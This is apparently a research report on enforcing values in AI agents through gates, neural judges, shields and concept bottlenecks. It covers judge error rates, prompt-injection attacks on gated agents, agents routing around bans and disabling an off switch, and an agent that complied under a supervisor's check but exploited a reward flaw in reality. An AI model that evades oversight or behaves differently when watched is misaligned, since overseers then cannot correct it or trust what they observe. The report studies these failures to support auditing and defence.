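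In every comparison in the table, the agents completed more tasks with the checks. The gains were statistically significant on two of the three benchmarks, but could be due to chance on τ²-bench, which had only 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked call helps because the agent learns what the problem is from the error message and tries a permitted alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result.

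LeanGuard's results are less favourable. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 τ²-bench tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms. Without LeanGuard, at least 33 forbidden calls went through and changed records, in 28 of 1,390 runs (2%). With LeanGuard, none did. The 2% rate is far below Hong and colleagues' rates, partly because Sankar and colleagues found these calls by replaying logs and could not tell from the logs whether a customer had consented.

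Task completion fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LeanGuard refused calls without giving reasons. When it gave reasons, completion was 70.9%, and the difference from 72.7% could be due to chance. With reasons, completion rose by 2.4 percentage points on airline tasks and 2.5 on telecoms tasks, but fell by 7.9 on retail tasks. Hong and colleagues used only the airline tasks from τ²-bench and always gave reasons, so the two studies roughly agree where they overlap. The retail result suggests that checks do not generally improve an agent's work.

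Giving reasons for refusals also reduced repetition. The two-billion-parameter model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions when refusals came without reasons, and 144 blocked calls for 104 actions when they came with reasons. Across all five models, the share of refused actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to only 9.1%.

Very cautious permissions can reduce success on ordinary tasks far more. In a separate benchmark of malicious instructions, LeanGuard allowed agents to read records but not to change them. The success rate of attacks given directly to the agent fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success on ordinary telecoms tasks, which rarely require changes to records, barely fell.

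### Why a gate enforces only safety properties

Checks of this kind cannot enforce some requirements, however well people write the rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. Such a mechanism can use only the steps taken so far, not the program's future steps or what the program might have done in another run. Like a shield, it can therefore enforce only safety properties.

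*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this to language-model agents whose actions cannot be undone. Ray studies a gate, meaning a governor that decides on each action before it takes effect. A good gate must be sound, so that the actions it allows never break the policy, and transparent, so that it never blocks or alters anything in a sequence of actions that complies. Without the transparency condition, a gate that blocked everything would count as good.

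No gate can meet both conditions for the policy "every payment is eventually confirmed". If the gate blocks a proposed payment, it may have interfered with an agent that would have followed the policy by confirming the payment afterwards. If the gate allows the payment, the agent might never confirm it, and the money has already gone. Waiting doesn't help, because a confirmation could always come later, so no particular moment counts as the violation.

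The same argument works for every policy that is not a safety property. Each such policy can be broken by an endless sequence of actions, even though the agent could still comply after any finite number of steps in that sequence. A transparent gate therefore has to allow each action in turn, and so it allows the whole sequence.

If the payment can wait, a system that can hold it until the confirmation arrives avoids the problem. Designers can also change the rule to "never pay without prior confirmation", which is a safety property. LeanGuard enforces this kind of rule when it requires the customer's consent before an exchange.

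Setting a deadline is of limited help in enforcing a rule. "Confirm every payment within ten minutes" is a safety property, but a gate can't make the agent write a confirmation or stop time from passing. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. To be sure of avoiding a violation, the gate would have to block the original payment.

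Rule checks can easily enforce spending limits. If an agent may send each recipient at most $500 a day, the gate keeps a running total of the day's payments to each one. When a recipient's total is $430, the gate allows another payment of $70 but blocks one of $100. The rule "Send nothing after the user withdraws access" is even simpler to enforce, since the gate only has to record whether the user has withdrawn access.

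An auditor might want to know whether a rule can ever block anything, since a mistake could leave it with no effect. Ray also proves that a program can always determine this for rules that compare growing totals with fixed limits, but that no program can do so in every case if the rule language adds two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. Designers who want auditable rules therefore have a good reason to choose a less powerful language.

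### Why "contains private data" needs a judge

One of Ray's examples is an assistant that must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Code can check whether a recipient is on the list, and it can recognise a credit card number. But the sentence "the woman in flat 4 is back from the clinic" identifies someone and reveals something about her health without a name or a credit card number. Any set of forbidden patterns will miss sentences like this one or block many harmless ones.

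The gate therefore needs a neural judge, which gives each email a score for how likely it is to break the rule. The designer sets a threshold, and the gate blocks emails that score above it. Raising the threshold lets more violations through, while lowering it blocks more harmless emails.

To test the theory, Ray uses an artificial judge whose scores follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless actions score 0 on average, and violations score 2.5. On a bell curve, 5% of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so a company that wants to miss only 5% of violations has to flag every action that scores above 0.855 (2.5 − 1.645). This would also flag 19.6% of harmless actions.

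If 20 of every 1,000 emails contain private data, the gate stops 19 of them and misses one. It also blocks about 192 of the 980 harmless emails, or roughly ten for every real violation that it stops. Other thresholds give different mixtures:

| Threshold | Violations missed | Harmless emails blocked | Result for 20 violations and 980 harmless emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 1% | 43% | 0.2 missed, 422 wrongly blocked |
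| 0.855 | 5% | 20% | 1 missed, 192 wrongly blocked |
| 1.25 | 11% | 11% | 2 missed, 104 wrongly blocked |

With only this judge's scores, no rule can block fewer harmless emails without missing more leaks. To do better, the designer needs a better judge or more information about each email. As with the Guard in GRACE, setting the threshold involves a moral choice that the written rule leaves out, here how much inconvenience the company will accept to prevent one leak.

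Errors also accumulate over repeated attempts, as they do with a shield that limits only the risk of each action. If an agent tries to send 20 violating emails and the judge's errors are independent, a 5% miss rate gives a 64% chance that at least one gets through. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a miss rate of only 0.26%. The gate would then need a threshold of about −0.30, which would block about 62% of harmless emails.

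Real judges have the same trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for both stages of Claude Code's judge. The first stage, a quick filter, blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage rechecks whatever the filter flagged, which cuts false blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite shared history.

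Asking a person to approve an action is not necessarily safer than relying on the judge. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and changed one approval request in each session to show a dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, but ordinary Claude Code users also approve 97% of requests. Every rule that relies on user confirmation, including the one for bank transfers, has this weakness, because code can check that someone clicked "approve" but not that they read the request.

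### When blocking changes the next proposal

A judge's error rates usually come from recorded actions. If nothing was blocking the agent when those actions were recorded, the records show only what it proposes when unblocked. Once a gate blocks an action, the agent may try another that never appeared in the records.

Ray shows how much this can matter with two imaginary agents that each take two steps and propose a violation on the first step 20% of the time. If the gate allows the first step, both agents always do something harmless on the second, so records made without a gate look identical. If the gate blocks the first step, agent A still does something harmless on the second, but agent B proposes a new violation half the time.

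Now suppose the judge gives every action the same score and the designer will accept no violations. The gate has to block every first step, 80% of which are harmless. With agent A, it can then allow the second step, so it blocks an average of 0.8 harmless actions per run. With agent B, it has to block the second step too, which raises the average to 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The designer could not determine from the original records which average to expect.

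Ray also looked for this effect in a real agent, using 389 tasks that contained planted malicious instructions. The agent did each task with and without a gate. With one judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. With another judge, which intervened less often, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changed the agent's later conduct. Some of them may be due to chance, since agents often behave differently when they repeat a task. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, the largest model solved 43 tasks when refusals came without reasons but failed the same tasks when refusals came with reasons. In 35 of those failures, it had not received a refusal.

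Across a larger set of 949 runs per condition, the first judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 by blocking 78% of the agent's calls. The agent's success rate on its actual tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

Hong and colleagues' results suggest that blocking can also improve what an agent does next. Either way, an auditor has to run a gated agent with the gate on to learn how it behaves. The auditor can replay old records to find which actions the gate would have stopped, but not what the agent would have done instead.

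### Limits and permissions, care and duties

Spending limits and permissions are well suited to rule checks. A rule about who owns an order, or whether a customer has confirmed a purchase, applies to a particular action and depends on facts that a database can store. If the agent has no other way to reach the same result, the rule also constrains what the agent does. Lowering a daily limit from $500 to $300 takes effect with the next payment, and the new limit stays in place if the language model is replaced.

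Duties to act are much harder to enforce. Suppose a hospital's agent must alert a nurse whenever a patient reports chest pain. If the agent does nothing, the gate has no proposal to check. A designer could forbid the agent from closing the conversation until it has sent the alert, but the agent could still leave the conversation open and never send it. A system like AgentSpec could do more than a gate and send the alert itself, but it would still need a neural judge to recognise that "it feels like someone is sitting on me" is a report of chest pain.

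Fairness over time has a similar problem. Suppose a shop's agent approves 60 of 100 refund requests from one group of customers and 40 of 100 similar requests from another, though every refund may be within the rules. A requirement that the rates eventually even out is not a safety property, because later decisions could always restore the balance. The shop could instead require that the rates never differ by more than ten percentage points after the first 100 requests from each group. A gate cannot grant refunds that the agent never proposed, so it could enforce this limit only by refusing refunds to the first group, which would make some customers worse off without helping any others.

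Care depends on what the agent notices and how it responds, and much of that never appears in a tool call. For example, if a customer writes that her husband has died and asks about cancelling his ticket, an agent that replies with only the correct refund amount passes every check on ownership, payment and consent. A neural judge can rate the wording of a reply, with the same trade-off between misses and false blocks as for private data.

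## Do learned agents work around an explicit value layer?

Training pushes an agent toward whatever earns a high score. If a module then forbids some of that behaviour, the agent may settle on other behaviour that the module allows and that scores nearly as well. Alcaraz's taxi did this when it waited for the evening exception to the speed limit. How often this happens depends on the agent's incentives and training algorithm.

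### The nearest unblocked strategy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the problem will keep recurring. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the technical explainer site Arbital, describes an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and it switches to cocaine. They add penalties for all the listed drugs, and it starts looking for a new drug. After more patches it goes back to taking out the rubbish, until it becomes capable enough to find options that nobody has penalised.

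The argument has three premises:

1. The agent searches a rich space of options for high scores.
2. The ban covers less than the programmers meant.
3. The best remaining option resembles the banned one, because whatever made the banned option score well also raises the scores of its neighbours.

The premise about search is true of a planner that compares options as it runs and of a policy still in training, but not of a policy that isn't retrained after the ban is added. When Neufeld put a filter on a Pac-Man agent trained only for reward, the agent won fewer games and did not find a new strategy. Language-model agents are an intermediate case because their weights stay fixed during a task, but they can read a refusal and propose something else.

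The space also has to contain more options than the designer can check. In noughts and crosses, a designer who bans the centre square can confirm that none of the other eight plays the same role. The designer of the battery shield can likewise check every state in the model, but not anything the model leaves out.

Whether a ban covers less than people meant depends on how exactly the value can be defined. Arbital points out that "poisonous" is one word, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated boundary. Chess is too complicated for anyone to list all the good moves, but programmers don't have to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning, because the rules define checkmate exactly. A spending cap is similarly exact, but a ban on manipulating customers is more like a ban on poison, because manipulation is also hard to define.

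The claim about resemblance is the weakest of the three. If the banned option scores 10, a harmless one 9, and a harmful one similar to the banned option 8, the agent picks the harmless one and the ban works. Even in Arbital's story, some patches lead to good behaviour for a while. The argument is a reason to expect trouble when the range of options grows, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often a patch will fail.

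However, a reader of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives a real example. Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame, and its fleets exploited a rule that let damaged warships trade places with ships in the rear. The organisers changed the rules, but by Lenat's account the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole let a damaged ship sink itself so that it would not slow the fleet.

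A critic in the comments on Arbital's page doubts that anyone sensible would build a system to maximise one explicit quantity and then rule out bad solutions with improvised penalties. Yudkowsky replies that advanced agents will probably maximise something over a rich space at some point, whatever their designers intend. The critic's doubt offers limited reassurance about the designs in this report, because an agent trained for reward, with a module that forbids certain actions, is fairly close to the arrangement he or she calls doomed.

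Arbital recommends listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not. LeanGuard does this by requiring at least one permit for every call. This approach helps only if the permits are narrow, and a permit for "any Python program" is too broad.

### Could an agent learn what the patches have in common?

In a post, Armstrong proposes another solution, in which a robot treats a growing list of prohibitions as examples and infers the general rule. For example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and the owner adds another rule. From these rules, the robot could infer "don't break vases". More ambitiously, a robot might learn from "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings" that it should not imprison small children.

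Networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts their weights in small steps, tend to generalise beyond their examples. One of Armstrong's readers attributes this to a preference for simple patterns, and "no vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replies that this preference helps only when the intended rule is also the simplest. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is a simple rule that fits all the data.

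Patches have a similar flaw. People write them only for damage they have noticed, so the rules "avoid damage" and "avoid damage that people notice" fit every patch equally well. More patches of the same kind cannot distinguish the two rules. Training would need examples of damage that the owner would normally have missed, and someone would have to search for them.

Armstrong left open whether enough examples could convey the rest of what people want without the agent learning to manipulate them. He later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post. Learning from patches also makes auditing harder, because auditors can read the list of patches, but the general rule that the agent inferred from it is in the trained weights.

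### Planners that maximise a rating

A module that rates plans has a different weakness from one that only forbids things. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, the researcher Alex Turner argues that an agent that cares only about a high rating has an incentive to search for plans that the rating procedure overvalues. Even without that motive, picking the top-rated plan favours plans that were overrated by mistake.

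Suppose every plan is really worth 50, and the module's ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. If a planner picks the highest-rated of n plans, the error in that plan's rating averages 10 × m(n), where m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

That error does no harm here, because the plans are all equally good. Suppose also that one plan in 1,000 is worthless but has a feature that makes the module always rate it 100.

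| Plans rated | Average top rating among ordinary plans | Average error in that rating | Chance that a misread plan is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65.4 | 15.4 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 75.1 | 25.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 82.4 | 32.4 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 88.5 | 38.5 | over 99.9% |

A planner that rates ten plans will almost always choose an ordinary one, but a planner that rates 10,000 will almost always choose a worthless one, because an ordinary plan hardly ever gets a rating above 100. Both planners use the same value module, so an auditor who tested it on ten typical plans would probably find only modest errors.

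Searching less works as a remedy in the table because the ten plans are a random sample. The low figures no longer apply if developers trained the planner on the module's ratings, because its ten proposals then result from a much larger search during training.

Designers could also ask for an acceptable plan instead of the best one. If the planner picks at random among plans rated 60 or more, the average error for ordinary plans is about 15 however many plans it considers, and only about one choice in 160 is a misread plan. But raising the threshold gradually makes this method as dangerous as asking for the best plan. At 90, very few ordinary plans qualify, and about 97% of the acceptable plans are misread ones.

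Marking down high ratings does not help much here. If the designer applies the same discount formula to every plan and higher ratings stay higher, the planner still picks the same plan. The discount only gives the owner a more realistic idea of what an ordinary plan is worth.

Turner's answer is to avoid building agents that aim at ratings. In Turner's example, an agent trained to care about diamonds would have no reason to look for plans that merely get an evaluator to report a high diamond count. That may be right, but the agent's concern for diamonds would then be in its weights. Training might have produced a slightly different concern, and an auditor would have no module to read.

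### When the executed action is not the chosen one

These arguments leave open which training methods produce agents that respond to a module at all. Langlois and Everitt (2021) worked this out for several reinforcement-learning algorithms in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They asked partly because an agent in an earlier experiment by William Saunders and colleagues had learned to defeat a trained action filter.

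Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process. It consists of states S, actions A, the probability P_S(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Langlois and Everitt add one element to get a modified-action Markov decision process:

(S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ)

The new element, P_A(a | π, s), is the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without a module, this is the probability that the policy chooses a. A shield that blocks some actions is a special case. Because P_A depends on the whole policy, the definition also covers a supervisor who tests the policy in one situation before letting it act in another.

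The algorithms differ in how they estimate what an action will lead to:

| Algorithm | What it learns from | Response to the module |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The reward, plus the estimate for the best next action, whether or not the module would allow it | Ignores it |
| Virtual Sarsa | The reward, plus the estimate for the next action the policy would choose | Ignores it |
| Empirical Sarsa | The reward, plus the estimate for the next action the agent executes | Allows for it in later steps, but not in the current one |
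| Evolution strategies | The total reward of each complete policy it tries | Allows for it everywhere |

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best without the module. Empirical Sarsa, if it converges, can favour states in which the module interferes less. Evolution strategies can also favour such states, or adjust the current action or the policy itself to avoid interference.

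### A robot outside a ward

A two-state example shows the difference. A delivery robot stands outside a hospital ward. It can leave its parcel at the desk, which earns 4 and ends the trip, or enter the ward, which earns 0. Inside, it can take a fast route close to the beds, which earns 10, or a slow route, which earns 6. The module forbids the fast route and catches 90% of attempts to take it. When an attempt is caught, the robot stops and earns 0. There is no discounting.

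| Training | Outside the ward | Choice inside the ward | Average reward | Interventions per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa | Enter | Fast route | 1 | 90 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Use the desk | Fast route, if it were inside | 4 | 0 |
| Evolution strategies, if they find the best policy | Enter | Slow route | 6 | 0 |

Q-learning records a reward of 10 each time the robot completes the fast route, and the stops separately under "stop". It therefore values the ward at 10, the reward for its best action there, and the robot keeps trying the fast route. Empirical Sarsa averages what happens after the robot enters the ward, which gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. The desk is better, so the robot avoids the ward, although it would still try the fast route if someone put it inside. Evolution strategies compare the totals of 1, 4 and 6.

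In this example, the agent that responds most fully to the module also behaves best. Suppose a third route, close to the patients in wheelchairs, earns 9. The hospital would object to this route too, but the rule mentions only beds. The reward-maximising robot switches to it and still causes no interventions. Here, whether an agent responds to the module by complying or by finding a workaround depends on what the rule covers.

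The example also depends on which action the training software records. If it recorded the proposed action instead of the executed one, the Q-learning agent would value the fast route at 1 and choose the slow route. Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to train an agent whose actions a safety method may change: record the proposed action, record it with a penalty for needing correction, record the executed action, or combine the last two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training the part of the agent that estimates future reward on the executed action. In a Q-learner, that can keep the agent from learning how the module affects its actions.

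The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to execute every action in every state repeatedly. A module that blocked every attempt at the fast route would break this condition. The robot would never learn how much reward the route gives, so its behaviour could depend on the starting estimate the programmer entered.

### What the agents did in the experiments

In Langlois and Everitt's main experiment, agents could do a task in simulation or in reality, and in either case could complete it properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Proper completion earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 and 3. When an agent chose reality, a supervisor first checked what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received −3.

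The environment sent agents to the place they had not chosen 10% of the time. The average rewards below follow from these rules:

| Algorithm | Where it chose to work | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
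| Conduct the supervisor wanted | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the supervisor's check and exploited the flaw in reality. This behaviour was observed, but in a tiny environment designed to allow it. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their poor scores, because their repeated failures show the supervisor that the reward is faulty.

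An agent that ignores interventions also ignores damage that changes its actions in the same way, unless the designer records the two differently. In a second environment, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. In a third, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky but did not disable the switch. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite.

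*Discovering Agents* (2022), a later causal analysis of the same kind of problem, notes that ignoring the override mechanism is generally suboptimal for the agent. An agent that pursues reward more effectively may therefore respond to a module that a simple Q-learner ignores. The table of algorithms is not a reliable forecast for language models, because the convergence proofs cover agents that store a separate estimate for every state and action. Developers also often train language models with relatives of REINFORCE, which behaved differently from all the other algorithms in one test. Langlois and Everitt, who ran the test, left REINFORCE's behaviour for future work.

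### What a falling number of interventions means

Suppose a module intervened 90 times in an agent's first 1,000 actions and nine times in a later 1,000. The owner might conclude that the agent has learned the value. Ignoring false alarms, though, the number of interventions is

interventions = N × v × c

where N is the number of actions, v is the share that violate what the owner meant, and c is the share of those violations that the module catches. The log contains N and the number of interventions, but not v or c.

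| Period | v | c | Interventions | Violations the module missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 10% | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Later, if the agent violates the value less | 1% | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Later, if it violates the value in ways the rule does not describe | 10% | 9% | 9 | 91 |

The two later rows would produce the same number of entries in the log. The second kind of change can happen without any intention to deceive, since training can favour unblocked behaviour just because it earns more reward. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes a more worrying scenario, in which developers repeatedly catch and punish an AI's misbehaviour and thereby select for misbehaviour that is harder to catch, until they see none at all. This scenario is based on reasoning about incentives, not on an observed case.

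A steady or high count is ambiguous too. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats a perfect filter, which changes every unsafe action and no others, as part of the environment. It proves that an agent that learns the best policy in the filtered environment does as well as the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays in place. The agent never needs to learn the safety rule. If the filter replaces an unsafe proposal with the best safe action, the agent loses no reward by proposing the unsafe one and may keep doing so indefinitely.

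Interventions can also make later behaviour worse for reasons unrelated to reward. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated drones that keep a running memory of their observations. After a supervisor took over and then handed control back, the drones were more likely to collide because their memory held less usable information about the task. A redesigned network cut these collisions by 74%. An auditor who saw only the crashes might wrongly suspect that the drone was resisting supervision.

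An auditor needs evidence from outside the module to distinguish between the explanations for a falling count. The most direct evidence is a random sample of the actions the module allowed, judged by people who know what the owner meant and not just how the rule is worded. In the example, a sample of 50 allowed actions would include at least one violation about 5% of the time if the agent had improved, and more than 99% of the time if it had switched to violations the rule doesn't cover. The judges have to be able to recognise a violation, which is easier for a route past a wheelchair than for subtle manipulation.

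The agent's reward cannot replace such a sample. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tests, an agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward even though it slipped into lava throughout training.

The auditor should also count how often the agent enters situations where the rule applies. The Empirical Sarsa robot causes no interventions because it has stopped entering the ward, and a record of its routes would show this. The change may have a harmless cause, such as the ward ordering fewer parcels, so the auditor has to compare the routes with the deliveries people requested.

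Another test is to remove the module in simulation. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained simulated drones to fly a figure of eight while a filter corrected unsafe commands. They penalized each correction during training and varied the weight of the penalty. The best possible score was 250.

| Weight of the penalty | Average score with the filter | Average score without it |
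|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, all four versions scored similarly and none broke a safety limit. With it off, two could barely follow the course, and all four broke the limits, though less often when the penalty had been larger. The test shows how much an agent relies on its filter, not whether it works around it. It also can't reveal behavior that the filter allowed, so it doesn't replace the sample of allowed actions. No one should try it on a real agent that could do harm.

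An auditor can rule out some explanations by checking the training history for which action the software recorded, whether interventions reduced the reward, and whether developers updated the weights after adding the module. If the weights did not change after that, new training cannot explain the fall from 90 interventions to nine, and the auditor should look for a change in the tasks, the module's settings, or the agent's memory.

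## Can a network pass information around its own value concepts?

A learned agent can work around a module outside the network because it has other ways to reach the same result. A concept bottleneck is meant to prevent this by placing the readable part inside the network. One part of the network, g, turns the input x into the named concepts, and another part, f, computes the decision, f(g(x)), from those concepts alone.

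Suppose an agent decides whether to share a customer's data with an advertising partner. Its concept layer could hold one number for "the customer has consented", another for "the data reveal an illness" and another for "sharing could cause harm". People would have to label many examples of each concept to train this layer, and they would often disagree about whether sharing could cause harm.

Most of the evidence on concept bottlenecks comes from classifying images and tables, so it bears on values only by analogy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) is more relevant because it studies agents with concept layers, in a simulated cooking task.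 The agents did very slightly worse when given the true concepts in place of their own estimates, which suggests that the estimates carried extra information.

### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train g and f:

| Training | What f learns from | Knee error (grades run from 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
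| Sequential | The outputs of a finished g | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | The outputs of g while both parts are still changing | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | – | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Joint training minimises

decision error + λ × concept error

where the designer chooses λ. If λ is small, the network gains little by keeping its concepts true to their names.

The concept layer didn't lower accuracy on the knees, but lowered it by a few points on the birds. It also made it possible to correct concepts, and correcting just two cut the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained network did best. But a joint network with λ = 0.01 graded the knees slightly worse when Koh and colleagues gave it the true concepts, because its f had come to depend on something in the learned concept values that the true values lacked.

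### The missing digits

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a network's concept values can carry information beyond what the concepts mean. Their network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were now always false, so a prediction based on them should have been right half the time. It was right 69% of the time.

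The first network, g, finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so its training gave it no reason to encode whether a digit was odd or even. The extra information came from its probabilities. g gives a digit that looks a little like a 4 a higher probability of being a 4 than one that looks nothing like it, so that probability shows roughly where the digit lies among all the others. The second network learned which positions tend to belong to odd digits.

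Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) and got 67.3% accuracy. When they rounded each probability to yes or no, accuracy fell to 50.5%.

### What 0.62 and 0.58 can mean

Joint training adds an incentive to leak information. Suppose a company trains its data-sharing agent on past decisions by staff, who shared big spenders' data whether or not those customers had consented. Half the customers are big spenders. Many messages are ambiguous about consent, and 60% of the customers who send them have consented, both among big spenders and among the rest. The output for "has consented" should therefore be 0.60 for all customers who send ambiguous messages.

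The network can instead output 0.62 for big spenders and 0.58 for the rest, while f shares the data whenever the number is above 0.60. The decision then depends entirely on spending, even though both numbers read as "probably consented" and the concept is as accurate as before.

This raises the average concept error only slightly, from 0.6730 to 0.6738 in cross-entropy, the standard measure of error for probabilities. Meanwhile, the decision error can fall from 0.69, the score for always predicting 50%, to nearly zero. Raising λ may not prevent this, because the network could use 0.601 and 0.599 instead, which would raise the concept error even less.

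Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define this kind of leakage using mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the learned one and Y the outcome, task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In other words, the learned concept carries more information about the outcome than the true concept does. In the example, true consent carries no information about whether staff shared the data, so I(C; Y) is 0 bits. Knowing the learned number is enough to know the outcome, so I(Ĉ; Y) is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome that is equally likely either way.

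### Was there ever a bottleneck?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes leakage to the training objective, which rewards each component of the layer for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for encoding other information. In the worst case, a component could encode the whole input and still meet the objective.

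To test this, they left some facts about each image out of the concept list. They trained one classifier to guess an omitted fact from the true concepts, and another to guess it from the true concepts plus the network's concept layer. The second classifier's improvement over the first, as a share of the total uncertainty about the fact, is the "hidden information" in the table. They also tried to reduce it with a penalty that pulls each component toward a fixed value for its concept, such as 3 for yes and −3 for no.

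| Images | Hidden information, ordinary network | Hidden information, bottleneck | Hidden information, strongest penalty | Accuracy, bottleneck | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple shapes) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
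| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the three sets of photographs, the bottleneck held about as much hidden information as a network with no concepts. On Shapes3D, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that contain little information about shape, yet the bottleneck named every shape correctly. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to 30.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes, so nearly all of the original performance came from leakage.

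The penalty worked well on artificial images and much less well on photographs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the hidden information remains hard when images vary a lot. Their measure also covers only the facts chosen for testing. With a weak penalty on Shapes3D, the measured hidden information fell to 2.5%, yet accuracy stayed at 100%. The measured facts were the colours of the floor and walls, so the layer could have lost most of the colour information and kept the shape.

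### Two networks with the same scores

Parisini and colleagues turned their definition into a score. For each concept, they subtract I(C; Y) from I(Ĉ; Y), divide by the total uncertainty about the outcome, and count negative results as zero. They then average over the concepts. The consent example would score 1, the maximum.

They tested the score on pairs of networks that ordinary measures cannot tell apart. In one pair, trained on simple shapes with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, both networks got every concept and every answer right. They then replaced the learned concepts with the true values. The λ = 0.1 network still got every answer right, but the λ = 0.01 network fell to about 33%, even though rounding its learned concepts would have given exactly the true values. The λ = 0.01 network also had the higher leakage score. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the score and the drop in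 performance when true values were substituted ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

In the experiments, leakage increased when λ was small, when the concept list was incomplete, and when f was too simple for the real relationship between concepts and outcome. Raising λ reduced leakage in networks that used probabilities but never eliminated it, and very high values sometimes ruined training or made leakage rise again.

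However, a low leakage score does not show that a network bases its decisions on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.0017 for one design, against 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck. That design scores low because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so the answer does not depend on information leaking through them.

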